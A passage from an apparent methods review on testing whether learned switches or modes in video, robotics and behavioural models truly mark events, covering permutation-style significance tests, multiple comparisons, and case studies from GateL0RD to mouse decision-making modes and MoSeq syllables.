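The figure of 6.6 chance matches applies when onsets are equally likely throughout the recording. If the arrivals and the onsets all fell in the first half, for unrelated reasons, chance would produce about 13 matches.

Slowly changing series make this problem much worse. If mode 3 and an object's presence each last about 400 frames at a time, 10,000 frames contain only about 25 stretches of each. A standard statistical test treats every frame as new evidence, so a few chance overlaps look like thousands of confirmations. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations", citing the correlation between death rates and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a more recent, satirical example, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer showed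 that 70% of neurons recorded in mouse brains correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated variable that switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials. Over 200 trials, the usual regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Even on held-out data, the neurons appeared to predict the variable in 54% of simulations when the held-out trials formed continuous blocks, because a slow drift carries over from one block to the next.

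A fair test compares the real score with scores from data in which each series keeps its slow structure but the link between the series is broken. Several methods of producing such data are better than shuffling single frames, which destroys the slow structure as well as the link.

**Circular shift.** The researcher slides the whole mode sequence along by, say, 2,300 frames, moves the part that runs off the end to the start, and matches again. This keeps the gaps between onsets, apart from the one at the join. If none of 999 random shifts reaches 40 matches, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test is valid only if a shifted sequence is as plausible as the original. Harris found that it gave far too many false alarms for drifting signals, partly because of the jump at the join. Trends can also cause false alarms. If mode 3 and arrivals are both common early in every clip, shifting separates them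 and makes the real score look unusually high. *Insights in neuronal tuning* reports good results with a modified circular shift, but one of its reviewers pointed out that there is no proof of when the modification works.

**Swapped episodes.** The researcher pairs the modes of one clip with the arrivals of another, lining up their first frames. Any match that depends only on the time since the clip began remains after the swap, so it counts as chance. In Harris's simulations, this test kept false alarms at the expected rate. He asks for at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. He also asks that they all be recorded under the same conditions, because a difference between clips, such as better lighting in the busier ones, can create a correlation.

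If the arrival times came from a random-number generator, the researcher can draw new sets of times by the same rule and score the original mode sequence against each set. Harris found this the most reliable of the methods he tested. It is also the only one that can support a causal conclusion, in this case that something about arrivals affects the mode.

*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a way to shift a single long recording without the join. The researcher takes the middle part of one series and compares it with the other series at every offset from −N to N. With N = 19, the two series count as related at the 5% level only if offset 0 scores higher than all 38 others. Among any 20 consecutive offsets, at most one can score higher than every other offset within 19 steps of it. If the series are unrelated and one of them is stationary, meaning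 that its statistics do not change over time, every offset has the same chance of doing so, and that chance is therefore at most 1 in 20. In simulations with two-valued series, the test raised 10 false alarms in 1,000 and detected 869 of 1,000 real relationships. Onset matching needs a larger N, because with a tolerance of five frames the offsets next to 0 score almost as well as 0.

### Searching many modes and events

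Researchers usually find a pair such as mode 3 and arrivals by comparing all the modes with several kinds of event and reporting the best match. Four modes and five events (arriving, bouncing, stopping, leaving and passing behind another ball) make 20 pairs to test. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of unrelated pairs give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Among 20 unrelated lists of 120 onsets, the best would match about 11 of the 50 arrivals, compared with an average of 6.6.

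The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 here. The smallest p-value that five swapped clips can give is 1/120, which is too large, so the researcher would need six clips, and the shift test would need N of at least 399. Another option is to repeat the whole search on each set of shifted or swapped data, record the best score each time, and compare the best score on the real data with those.

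A switch can pass a corrected significance test and still be a poor marker of an event. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, Tjitrahardja (2026) searched 16,384 features of a video model for ones that peak when an object in the scene starts to change. Across 1,000 clips, the strongest correlation between the time of a feature's peak and the time of the change was −0.15. Its p-value of 1.8 in a million is below the Bonferroni threshold of about 3 in a million. But the correlation is weak, and a marker's correlation should be positive, whereas this feature tended to peak slightly earlier when the change came later.

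Selection can also distort the size of an effect. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls using the same data to select and evaluate a result "double dipping". The remedy is to choose the mode, the event and the tolerance on half of the clips and compute precision and recall on the other half. Each clip should stay whole in the split, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The same caution applies to illustrations. For visual review, Tjitrahardja chose clips in which the feature peaked within about half a second of the annotated change, so their close timing is not evidence of alignment.

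Some matches result from the model's architecture rather than from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It reports a similar result in a language model with random weights, where some components of the model's activity correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of tests removes that result. In harder cases, the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a random network. An untrained table-top model could produce such a match, because a ball's arrival changes the input and any change in the input can flip a switch. If the untrained model also scores 0.47, the match doesn't depend on what the trained model learned.

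### Agreement across training runs

A second training run starts from different random weights and numbers its modes differently, so the researcher first has to match the labels. The researcher counts the frames shared by each pair of modes, one from each run, and then picks the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing quickly, even with many modes.

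Picking the mode with the highest F1 score in each run repeats the search and makes the runs look more consistent than they are. If mode 3 of the first run corresponds to mode 1 of the second, the researcher should score mode 1 on held-out clips, even if another mode does better. Pairing modes one to one can fail when the second run splits mode 3 in two, as the linear model of Dong and colleagues did with turns.

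The onsets that match no arrival are also worth comparing between runs. Suppose mode 3 and its counterpart each match 40 arrivals and switch on at 80 other moments. If those 80 moments are largely the same in both runs, the mode probably has a stable meaning broader than "arrival". If they differ, the link to arrivals is stable and the other onsets depend on the run.

### Separating rival readings

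A switch can pass all these tests by responding to something that merely accompanies arrivals. To check for this, the researcher needs clips in which only one of the two occurs.

An event such as a ball rolling into view also changes many pixels at once. *Variational Predictive Routing with Nested Subjective Timescales* (Zakharov, Guo and Fountas, 2021) presents a video model whose gates are designed to respond to change. At each level, the model measures how much a new frame changes its description of the scene. The gate opens if that change is large compared with recent ones, or if a prediction of change fits the frame better than the assumption that nothing has changed. When the known events in a video are also its main changes, a high F1 score can't distinguish a gate that detects events from one that detects change.

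Clips for the table-top model could show a lamp flicking on or a resting ball changing colour, with the pixel change matched to that of an arrival. If mode 3 comes on in 80% of arrival clips and 75% of lamp clips, it is mostly a change detector. If the figures are 80% and 5%, "arrival" is the better reading. A pale ball that creeps in over 30 frames would test the opposite case, an arrival that changes few pixels at a time.

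A switch that coincides with an event may be responding to something else that happens at the same time, even if the data contain equal numbers of each event. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, studied the hidden states of models that predict moving objects. They generated 300 sequences each of free motion, collision and occlusion, and kept the event labels out of the models' inputs. The equal counts prevent a guesser from scoring well by always choosing the most common event, and withholding the labels prevents the model from copying them. But a collision also changes an object's velocity abruptly, so a switch that distinguishes collisions from free motion could be responding to the change in velocity. Clips in which a ball swerves without touching anything would test that.

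**Elapsed time.** If balls usually arrive around frame 100, mode 3 may come on around frame 100 whether or not a ball arrives. Clips with earlier arrivals, later arrivals and no arrival show whether it follows the ball or the frame count. In Tjitrahardja's data, the annotated changes came on average near the middle of the clip. A feature that always peaked in the middle would show almost no correlation with the timing of the changes, because its peak would never move. The weak timing correlations therefore don't rule out that the features just track position in the clip, although Tjitrahardja takes them as evidence against this.

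**The agent's own turn.** Suppose the camera sits on a robot that chooses where to look. Objects then often come into view because the robot has turned. The researcher can record how often mode 3 comes on in each of four situations, here with invented figures:

| | An object comes into view | Nothing comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| The robot turns | 80% | 75% |
| The robot stays still | 10% | 5% |

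Turning changes the switch rate by 70 percentage points, and an object's arrival changes it by only five. Recall for arrivals would still be close to 80% if nearly all arrivals in the ordinary recordings followed a turn.

Redrawing the events is harder here because what the robot sees depends on what it has done. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes exact tests for experiments with this feature. In the simplest case, a random draw decides whether an object stands where the robot is about to look, and the objects do not influence later turns. The researcher can then keep the turns as they were and redraw only the objects. Existing recordings involve no randomisation, so a statistical test on them cannot rule out an unmeasured third factor.

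### What a perfect score would leave open

Suppose that in every training run, mode 3 came on within five frames of every arrival and at no other time, and stayed off in all the contrast clips. If every object in the test was a ball, "a round thing has arrived" would fit the results as well as "an object has arrived". Testing with boxes and cups could distinguish these two descriptions, but for any finite set of clips, some descriptions will fit equally well.

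The score would also not show what the model does with the mode, because a rule that only blurs the next frame could have the same timing as one that adds a moving object.

If the score were perfect, there would be no clips in which mode 3 comes on without an object. Such clips are useful evidence, so the researcher would have to create them by forcing mode 3 on while the table is empty.

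## Switches in simulated scenes with known events

Researchers can stage as many collisions or grasps in a simulator as a test needs and record each one exactly. But many interpretations of switches in simulated scenes are based on plots of a few sequences. Fewer studies score a switch against the full list of events, and fewer still apply a switch setting in new situations to see whether it has the same effect.

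### Gates that open at collisions and grasps

Gumbsch and colleagues trained GateL0RD, the network whose gates close fully, to predict the path of a ball on a simulated pool table. The input contains the ball's position but not its velocity, so the network has to keep the velocity in memory. The velocity changes abruptly when the ball hits a cushion. In the example plots, the gates open around these collisions, and the two numbers in memory that change seem to hold the horizontal and vertical velocity.

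For these plots, the network received only the first two positions and then continued from its own predictions. It received no real frames showing the ball bounce, so the gates opened at collisions it had predicted. This counts against a rival reading in which such a gate simply opens whenever a new frame contradicts the last prediction.

Which gates open depends on the penalty for opening them. On one sequence, the network with the highest of three penalties used two numbers for the velocity. With a tenth of that penalty, the network used three, and each collision changed a different one. With no penalty, it used five, and several changed at once. All three networks open their gates at collisions, but only the first has a gate that tracks horizontal velocity.

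A gate can also stay shut for reasons largely unrelated to the ball. The gating function is flat for negative inputs, so training gets no gradient through a closed gate. Even without a penalty, the network ended up opening its gates less than half the time. Gumbsch and colleagues think gates close at random during training and stay closed if they weren't helping the predictions.

A gate was interpreted as marking a grasp in a simulation where a robot arm reaches for a box and lifts it. The memory changes at about the time the network predicts that the gripper is holding the box. But in every training sequence the gripper first touched the box at step 5, so a gate that counted to five would have looked the same in training. The researchers also tested the networks on sequences with grasps at steps 6 to 10. GateL0RD's predictions got worse, but by less than those of the other networks, which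 makes a pure step counter unlikely. The input also includes the gripper commands, so the gate could be responding to the command to close the fingers, whether or not a box is between them.

Gumbsch and colleagues counted gate openings in a third task. An agent moves around a room, and when it reaches a terminal, it gains control of a robot in another room, which then moves with the agent's commands. The network's input includes both positions but not whether the agent has control. In the plotted examples, the memory changes when control begins and stays the same in sequences where the agent never reaches the terminal.

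Over the whole test set, at least one gate opened in 97.8% of the steps at which control began and in 8.9% of the other steps. The other steps are far more common, so they account for most of the openings. In a 50-step sequence where control begins once, these rates give about one correct opening and 4.4 others (49 × 0.089). This makes precision about 18% and the F1 score 0.31, so an open gate is a poor sign that control has just begun.

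This step-by-step count may be too strict. If a gate stays open for a few steps after control begins, each extra step counts as a false alarm. A tolerance window would remove these false alarms but not those from openings elsewhere in the sequence, and the published rates don't separate the two.

In training, the commands grew stronger over the course of each sequence, so their strength was a clue to how much time had passed. The test sequences used random commands without this trend. The gates were therefore open at the right moments even in data without this clue. GateL0RD, which relied on these gates, had a mean prediction error of 0.0011 on the test sequences over 20 training runs, compared with 0.0118 for a gated recurrent unit and 0.0173 for a long short-term memory network.

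### Ten networks that expect the same boundary

In *Developing hierarchical anticipations via neural network-based event segmentation*, Gumbsch, Adam and colleagues (2022) put GateL0RD inside a larger model that predicts a robot arm's next observation and action. They trained the full model ten times, starting from different random weights, on 25-step sequences of scripted movements.

The plots come from one of the ten networks. When the arm reaches for an object, grasps it and carries it to a goal, the memory changes when the hand gets to the object, again when the fingers have closed around it, and again when both arrive at the goal. When the arm only points at the goal, the number in the memory that changes on arrival is the same one that changed when the hand got to the object. When the arm stretches, there is no clear change.

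The plots fit two readings of that number equally well. "Arrival" is a natural one, but the number could also mean "the current movement is ending", because the scripted hand slows down as it nears any target, the command then changes, and the model also has to predict commands. A test in which the hand passes straight over an object without stopping would help to separate the two.

Results for the other nine networks come from a second network, which learns to predict what the arm will observe when the gate next opens. At step 2 of a reaching movement, the predictions from all ten training runs put the hand near the object. For pointing they put it at the goal, and for stretching they varied widely. The ten runs therefore divide the reaching and pointing movements in much the same places, although they share an architecture and a set of scripts. The ten runs again predicted a hand near the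 object when a planning method produced noisier movements that lift, push or flick the object.

The researchers then let the model choose, at each step, whether to observe the hand, the object or the goal without noise. It picked whichever left the least uncertainty about the hand's future position. When it minimized uncertainty about the hand's position at the next step, the model looked at the hand first and, on average, turned to the object only after the hand had touched it. When it minimized uncertainty about the hand's position at the next gate opening, it looked at the object before the hand touched it. In an earlier experiment with infants, six-month-olds tended to follow the hand, while infants of seven and eleven months looked at the object before the hand arrived.

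The gate openings evidently contain information about contact that another network can use, but the researchers arranged for that network to learn from them. In GateL0RD itself, a gate changes the memory, and we can't tell from these plots whether the new memory represents "holding an object" or some narrower fact that happens to improve the predictions.

### Modules that compete for the input

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's memory among several small recurrent networks, called modules. At each step, every module compares its state with the parts of the current input and an extra entry of zeros, and divides its attention among them with weights that add up to one. The modules that give the zero entry the least weight read the input and update their states, while the states of the others stay the same. The modules that update can also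 read from all the other modules.

Goyal and colleagues report that, on sequences made of distinct patterns, different modules become active for different patterns. The modules specialise much as experts do, but each module also has a memory, which it keeps while inactive.

The designer fixes how many competing modules win, so the same number update at every step, even if nothing in the scene has changed. Only the choice of winners can therefore indicate that something has happened. GateL0RD, by contrast, can leave all its gates shut on an uneventful frame, so the opening of a gate can itself indicate an event.

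Suppose the table-top model had six modules, two of which win at each step, and module 4 won whenever a ball rolled in. It might also win on an empty table if four of the others attended even less to the frame. To interpret module 4, a researcher would have to look at its attention weights as well as whether it won, because the weights show whether it attended strongly to the input or won only because other modules attended less.

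### A gate scored against colour changes

Zakharov and colleagues scored their gates against the events they had put into the videos. Their model, Variational Predictive Routing, has several levels, each of which represents the scene as its own probability distribution over hidden features. The lowest level updates on every frame. At each higher level, a gate controls whether the level updates.

1. The model takes the level's last description, p, and revises it in the light of the new frame, on the assumption that nothing has changed. Call the revised description q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the size of the revision: D_static = KL(q ‖ p). If the frame brings nothing new, this is zero.
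2. The model also predicts what the description will be after the next change, p′, and revises this prediction using the same frame to get q′. The size of that revision is D_change = KL(q′ ‖ p′).
3. The gate opens if D_static > D_change, because the frame then agrees better with the predicted change than with no change. This criterion catches expected events.
4. The gate also opens if D_static is more than 1.1 times its average over the last 100 steps. This criterion catches unexpected events.
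5. If the gate stays shut, the frame goes no further, and all higher levels keep their descriptions.

In one set of videos, a ball moves in straight lines and bounces off the walls. It changes colour at every bounce and also at random moments, with a probability of 0.1. Zakharov and colleagues gave the model two levels and compared when the second level's gate opened with when the ball changed colour. The F1 score was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over five training runs.

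For comparison, a gate that opened on every frame would score 0.18 if colour changes took up 10% of frames and 0.33 if they took up 20%. A score of 0.97 also rules out a gate that opens only at bounces, which would miss all the random colour changes, and one that opens at any movement, which would open on nearly every frame.

Variational Temporal Abstraction, a 2019 model that learns its boundary detector together with the rest of the model, scored clearly lower than Variational Predictive Routing on the moving ball and on a second set of videos, in which the colours of the floor, the walls and an object change at different rates. On the second set, the gates of Variational Predictive Routing again reached 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over five runs. A version that updated at fixed intervals did worse, so regular timing doesn't explain the result. When the ball moved slowly, the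 second level updated about 30% less often, and the F1 score remained high.

The designers wrote both criteria for opening the gate and chose the threshold, and training does not adjust any part of this rule. It is therefore true by design that the gate marks a change. Training determines the descriptions that the rule compares, and so which changes count as large. Through training, the model learned to describe colour at the second level and position at the first.

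The researchers checked this division by drawing random values for one level while holding the other fixed. New values for the second level changed the ball's colour but not its position. This supports the reading of the gate better than timing alone, because it shows what the gate lets the model update. However, the researchers chose two levels knowing that the videos had two changing features. With one level or four, the division might have been less tidy.

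The main reason the gate opens also changes during training. Tests on a simple series that jumped every ten steps showed that the criterion for expected events could not improve without the criterion for unexpected events, since an untrained model cannot yet predict changes. In training on the moving ball, the criterion for unexpected events caused most openings at 500 iterations, and the criterion for expected events caused most of them by 18,500. Even if the gate had the same F1 score at both points, it would have opened mostly because frames were unusual at the first and mostly because they matched a forecast at the second.

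The choice of threshold also affects the results. In a test with 100 trained models, changing the number of past steps in the average made little difference, but raising the multiplier from 1.1 to 1.2 lowered the F1 score.

In a more complex scene, it is less clear which events the gate should mark. Zakharov and colleagues recorded an agent's view as it walked through a maze of corridors, each with its own colour. In their examples, the second level's gate opens when the colour changes, and the third level's gate opens less often, at what seem to be larger changes of location. The rival model marks the turns between corridors. All these are reasonable ways to divide the walk, so a model's F1 score would depend on which one the researcher had chosen as the true list of events.

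### A switch that marks subgoals

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied a switch that marks a change in what an agent is trying to do. They first trained a model to predict the next action of agents that visit coloured squares in a particular order. The agent either moves around a grid or is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which the model must control joint by joint. The training data contain observations and actions but no labels for the agent's current target.

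The researchers then froze this model and attached a second network, the metacontroller, which adds Ue to the model's hidden state e about halfway through the layers. The matrix U depends on a short code z. A switch value βₜ between 0 and 1 acts as an update gate for z. When βₜ is near 0 the old code stays, and when it is near 1 a newly proposed code replaces it.

Training penalises proposals whose distribution departs from a standard bell curve, but it doesn't penalise switching itself. A proposal that the switch discards can follow that curve and avoid the penalty, so training favours putting information into a proposal only when a new code would improve the predictions. After training, βₜ was nearly always close to 0 or 1. In the plots, which show three sequences from each environment, the switches occur when the agent changes its target. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially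 perfect.

During this training, the part of the metacontroller that proposes codes has access to the whole sequence, including future steps. The plots therefore show that the switches divide a completed sequence in the right places, but they do not test whether the metacontroller could have recognised each new target as it came up.

The match also depended on how the researchers trained the system. With the first model frozen, switches lined up with the targets over a range of settings for the penalty. When they trained both networks together, most settings gave a single switch at the very start of the sequence, which left the sequence undivided even though the data contained the same subgoals.

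### Moving a setting to a new situation

The metacontroller's codes allow a stronger test than timing does. If a code means "go to the blue square", it should send the ant there from other places and at other times. Kobayashi and colleagues collected candidate codes by letting the ant move under randomly drawn codes and keeping those active when it reached a particular square. They then inserted these codes in new layouts.

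In one test, the researchers inserted a code at step 30, when the ant might already be heading for another square. The training data rarely contain such a change of course. The ant reached the intended square in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the insertion. In another test, they asked for a move between two squares that never followed each other in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%.

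The codes therefore carry over, but weakly, since the ant still failed in almost two-thirds of the attempts in the first test and three-quarters in the second. Some of the codes may have been poor examples, because an ant moving under random codes can wander onto the blue square by chance, and the method would then label the current code "blue". Inserting codes for other colours would also help show how much of the gain comes from the code's meaning. If a "red" code raised visits to the blue square too, part of the gain would come from the interruption.

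To test whether it matters that a code stays on for many steps, the researchers trained the system by reinforcement on longer tasks, rewarding it only for completing the whole sequence of squares. They used 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten base models. The full system learned to succeed. A version that had to adopt a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but did not improve within a million attempts. Keeping a code for many steps is therefore important for learning these tasks, although the comparison doesn't show how precise the switch times have to be.

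The same study gives a reason not to rely on probes to decide where to intervene. In the grid environment, linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onwards, and could still read it near the output. But when the researchers inserted a controller for a known subgoal at different depths, changing the hidden state worked best near the middle and was less effective in the late layers. By then, the earlier layers may already have turned the subgoal into a particular movement.

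### Meanings that the designers built in

*MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot world model that predicts how an object will move when a tool pushes or grips it. The model has one expert for pushing rigid objects, one for pushing soft objects and one for gripping soft objects. A router uses the recent motion to select exactly one expert at each step.

The router's choices agree closely with the true type of interaction (second column of the table). The other columns give the error in the predicted positions of the object's points for the full model, a version that blends the experts without labels for the router, and a single expert trained on everything.

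| Interaction | Routing accuracy | Error, full model | Error, no routing labels | Error, single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing rigid objects | 95.4% | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Pushing soft objects | 94.9% | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Gripping soft objects | 99.8% | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.037 |

The accuracy figures come from 50 interactions of each type, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Since 95.4% of 50 is not a whole number, each interaction presumably contributes several routing decisions, which are unlikely to be independent.

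The router learned this from labels, through a loss term that penalises any choice other than the correct expert. Zhu and colleagues had also trained each expert on its own type of interaction before the router was involved. The expert for rigid objects can only rotate and shift an object as a whole, while the other two can move every point separately. Saying that the rigid-object expert "means" rigid pushing therefore describes the design. The accuracy shows that the router can classify the type of interaction from recent motion.

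The version without routing labels could show whether the model discovers the types of interaction by itself, but Zhu and colleagues evaluate only its predictions. Its error is higher than the full model's in all three cases, and higher than the single expert's for pushing soft objects. These errors don't show whether its blending weights follow the types of interaction. Comparing the weights with the labels would help answer that and would be easy to add.

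A switch can also get its meaning from a training signal that contains no event labels. *HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) trains a video model on recordings of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. Its event detector uses differences between frames one, two and four steps apart. When the detector's score passes a threshold, a separate part of the network processes that frame. In the plotted episodes, the detector fires two or three times in every 16 frames, at moments such as the robot's first contact with the block.

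Training rewarded the detector for following the size of the state change, so it would not be a finding that the detector fires when the state changes a lot. The claim that it marks contact is stronger, but four plotted episodes give it little support. Contact starts the block moving, but the state would also change a lot if something else moved the block. Two of the four training runs failed for numerical reasons, so there is little evidence on whether different runs would mark the same moments.

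It therefore helps to ask how a switch might have behaved if training had gone differently. GateL0RD's gates could have opened at some other point in the ball's path, and the metacontroller did fail to find the subgoals when the researchers trained both networks together, so a match with events is a result in both cases. The router in MoRE could have failed to match its labels only by learning badly. Variational Predictive Routing falls between these cases because its rule for what counts as a change is fixed, but it learns how to divide the scene into things that can change.

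### Objects that vanish and reappear

None of these results directly supports the reading "an object has appeared". The closest task is Gumbsch and colleagues' Shepherd. A sheep walks down the screen at a constant speed and disappears behind a wall. When the agent pulls a lever, a gate in the wall opens and the sheep comes out at the same horizontal position. To catch the sheep, the agent has to place a cage before pulling the lever, so it must predict where the sheep will come out after more than 30 steps out of sight.

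Of the four kinds of network compared, only GateL0RD reliably learned to predict this position, so it must have kept some information about the sheep while it was out of view. A planner using GateL0RD's predictions caught the sheep more than half the time, which was more often than with any of the other networks.

For this task, Gumbsch and colleagues report prediction errors and success rates but not when gates open, so their results don't show whether a gate opens when the sheep disappears. The task can be solved with every gate shut while the sheep goes behind the wall, because the memory could already hold the sheep's horizontal position. A separate network fills the memory from the first two frames, before any gate has acted, and the horizontal position never changes because the sheep walks straight down.

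If a gate did open at that moment, it might only be responding to the fixed, out-of-range value that the simulator substitutes for the hidden sheep's coordinates. It could do so without representing anything about walls or hidden animals. A researcher could test for this by substituting the same value for one step while the sheep is in the open. If the gate opened then too, it would be a detector of missing input.

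The task also shows that appearing and disappearing objects place different demands on memory. A new object gives the network something to store, but when a known object goes out of sight, the right response may be to leave the memory unchanged. A network that handles occlusion well might therefore have no switch that flips when an object is hidden, and someone who looked only for switches that flip when events begin would miss what it had learned.

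Probes could find such information, since they don't need a switch to flip. The videos of free motion, collision and occlusion that Liu and Chen generated would suit this. But as with the late layers in the study by Kobayashi and colleagues, information that a probe can read may have little effect. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to change the stored position of the hidden object and check whether the model then predicts that it will reappear elsewhere.

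HCLSM divides each frame among 32 slots, each meant to hold one object. It estimates the probability that each slot is "alive", and it can activate a dormant slot when the others leave too much of the image unexplained. A slot coming alive is therefore meant to indicate that an object has appeared. Jaber and Jaber found that all 32 slots stayed alive throughout training, although the scene had only three objects, and that each object was spread over about ten slots. Because the slots were always alive, this switch carried no information about which objects were present.

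## Modes fitted to animal behaviour and checked against outside measurements

Researchers who fit switching models to animal behaviour have no true modes to score against. A simulator can record every collision, but there is no equivalent record of when a mouse stops paying attention. Researchers can instead name a mode using the data the model was fitted to, then test whether the name predicts a measurement that was not used in the fit. If they call a mode "engaged" because of the choices a mouse makes in it, the mouse should also behave differently in other respects during that mode.

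The value of such a check depends on how independent the new measurement is. Accurate predictions of held-out choices show that the model describes choices well, but they don't support any particular name for a mode. The switch between modes is also part of the researchers' model of the animal, and there may be no corresponding change in the brain at the same moments.

### "Engaged" and "biased" mice

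Trained mice make errors even when the right answer is obvious. These lapses can make up 10% to 20% of trials in rodent experiments. The standard model assumes that on each trial the animal ignores the stimulus with a fixed probability, whatever it did on the trial before. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested whether lapses come in runs instead.

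In their main experiment, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and a mouse turned a wheel towards it to earn water. The researchers used the first 90 trials of each session, when both sides were equally likely. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which moves between modes according to a fixed transition table. In mode k, the probability of choosing right is

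P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wₖ · x))

where x holds the contrast of the pattern (positive on the right, negative on the left), a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the side of the previous pattern. Each mode has its own weights wₖ. A large weight on contrast makes the choice follow the stimulus, and a large weight on the constant makes the mouse favour one side whatever appears. The coin-toss model is a special case with two modes, in which a lapse is equally likely after either mode.

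With three modes, the model predicted held-out choices better than the coin-toss model in all 37 mice, and its accuracy was 2.8% higher on average. In most mice, choices depended on the stimulus in one mode and favoured the left or the right in the other two. Ashwood and colleagues named these modes "engaged", "biased-left" and "biased-right". A typical engaged spell lasted 24 trials and a typical biased spell 12 or 13. If lapses occurred independently on 20% of trials, the average run of lapses would last 1.25 trials.

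One mouse chose correctly in 90% of engaged trials and about 60% of biased ones, but accuracy follows from the stimuli and choices already given to the model, so it isn't an outside check. Response times, which are an outside check, were distributed differently in the engaged and biased modes in every mouse, and the most extreme times came in the biased modes. In a second experiment, mice judged whether a light was flashing faster or slower than 12 times a second. They failed to answer in time on 21% of trials, and these failures were 3.2% more common outside the engaged mode.

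The response times suggest that the modes capture more than a pattern in the choices, but the test is lenient. With thousands of trials per mouse, even a small difference is statistically significant, and two slowly changing series can change together by chance. People and monkeys also make more errors on slow trials, and the biased modes contain more errors. Comparing only correct answers at the same contrast would show whether response times still differ between modes.

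"Engaged" also suggests attention or motivation, which the weights don't measure. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* addresses this more directly. In that study, mice worked on a running wheel with long pauses between trials, so their arousal ranged from drowsy to very high. They switched between several performance states in both a hearing and a vision task. Arousal helped predict these dynamics, as did movements that the task didn't require.

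The opposite label, "disengaged", which Ashwood and colleagues use for the biased modes, is harder to defend when a bias helps the mouse choose correctly. Later in each of their sessions, the pattern appeared on one side in 80% of the trials in a block, so a mouse could be right 80% of the time by always choosing that side without looking at the screen. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) fits a model with two "engaged" and two "disengaged" modes to a task whose odds change in this way. The mice performed well and tended to use strategies biased towards the likelier side in each block. A mouse that changes its bias to match the odds is attending to the task, even if it ignores the current stimulus. The article also cites earlier work in which mice relied on different neural circuits in different modes, which is better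 evidence that the modes matter than that their names are right.

The number of modes was partly a matter of judgement. Predictions kept improving slightly with four and five modes, but Ashwood and colleagues chose three because the result was simpler and easier to interpret. A fourth mode mostly split the "engaged" mode into two versions with slightly different biases. For the flashing-light task they chose four modes, including a "win-stay" mode in which mice tended to repeat a rewarded choice. Two modes were best for most of the 27 people who compared moving dots, and in both modes their choices followed the stimulus fairly well. *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* (2026) also reports distinct decision states, in 84 mice that could watch flashes for as long as they liked before choosing. Lasting modes therefore appear in several tasks, but the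 modes differ from task to task.

A model with three modes will describe any change as a jump, even a slow loss of interest. To test whether the changes were really abrupt, Ashwood and colleagues also fitted PsyTrack, a model whose weights drift a little on every trial. The three-mode switching model predicted held-out choices better in all 37 mice. In the same comparison on simulated data, the switching model did better when the simulated animal switched, and the two models did about equally well when it changed gradually. The switching model's clear advantage in real mice is therefore good evidence against steady drift, but weaker evidence against a process that drifts slowly most of the time and quickly now and then.

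### Syllables of movement

Wiltschko and colleagues introduced Motion Sequencing (MoSeq) in 2015, which applies a switching model to posture. A depth camera films a mouse from above, and the model's modes, called "syllables", are movements such as a turn, a pause or a rear (standing on the hind legs). *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior* points out that the camera records only the top two-thirds of the body, so the syllables describe overall body movement and leave out much else that a mouse does.

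*Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to ordinary video, in which a neural network tracks eight points on a mouse's ears and back. Given these points, the original model produced implausibly short syllables. Many began when a tracked point jumped although the mouse had not moved, so the model had found modes in the tracking errors. The new version puts an estimated pose between the syllable and the tracked points, and can attribute a sudden jump to noise. It found 25 syllables, typically 0.4 seconds long, that people could easily tell apart.

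Weinreb and colleagues compared Keypoint-MoSeq with B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper, three algorithms that group similar moments of movement. These produced much shorter states, with median lengths of 33 to 100 milliseconds. Recordings from a separate depth camera showed that Keypoint-MoSeq typically switched states twice per rear, once on the way up and once on the way down, while B-SOiD switched five to ten times. Yet the states of both methods predicted the mouse's height about equally well. Modes can evidently capture what the animal is doing even when they switch at the wrong times, so their content and boundaries need separate checks.

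Motion sensors on the head gave one check on the boundaries between modes. Acceleration and head direction tended to change abruptly when Keypoint-MoSeq switched, and did so less or not at all when the other methods switched. The sensors are a separate instrument, but they record some of the same movement as the video.

Weinreb and colleagues also used dopamine recordings, which are further removed from the video, from the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area involved in selecting actions. With all four methods, almost every state had a consistently high or low dopamine level. But dopamine usually rose at the start of a Keypoint-MoSeq syllable and was usually flat at the start of the other methods' states. Aligning the dopamine signal to random moments inside each state, instead of to its start, changed the average signal for Keypoint-MoSeq but made little difference for the others. Random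 moments keep the content of a state but discard its timing, so this result supports Keypoint-MoSeq's boundaries in particular.

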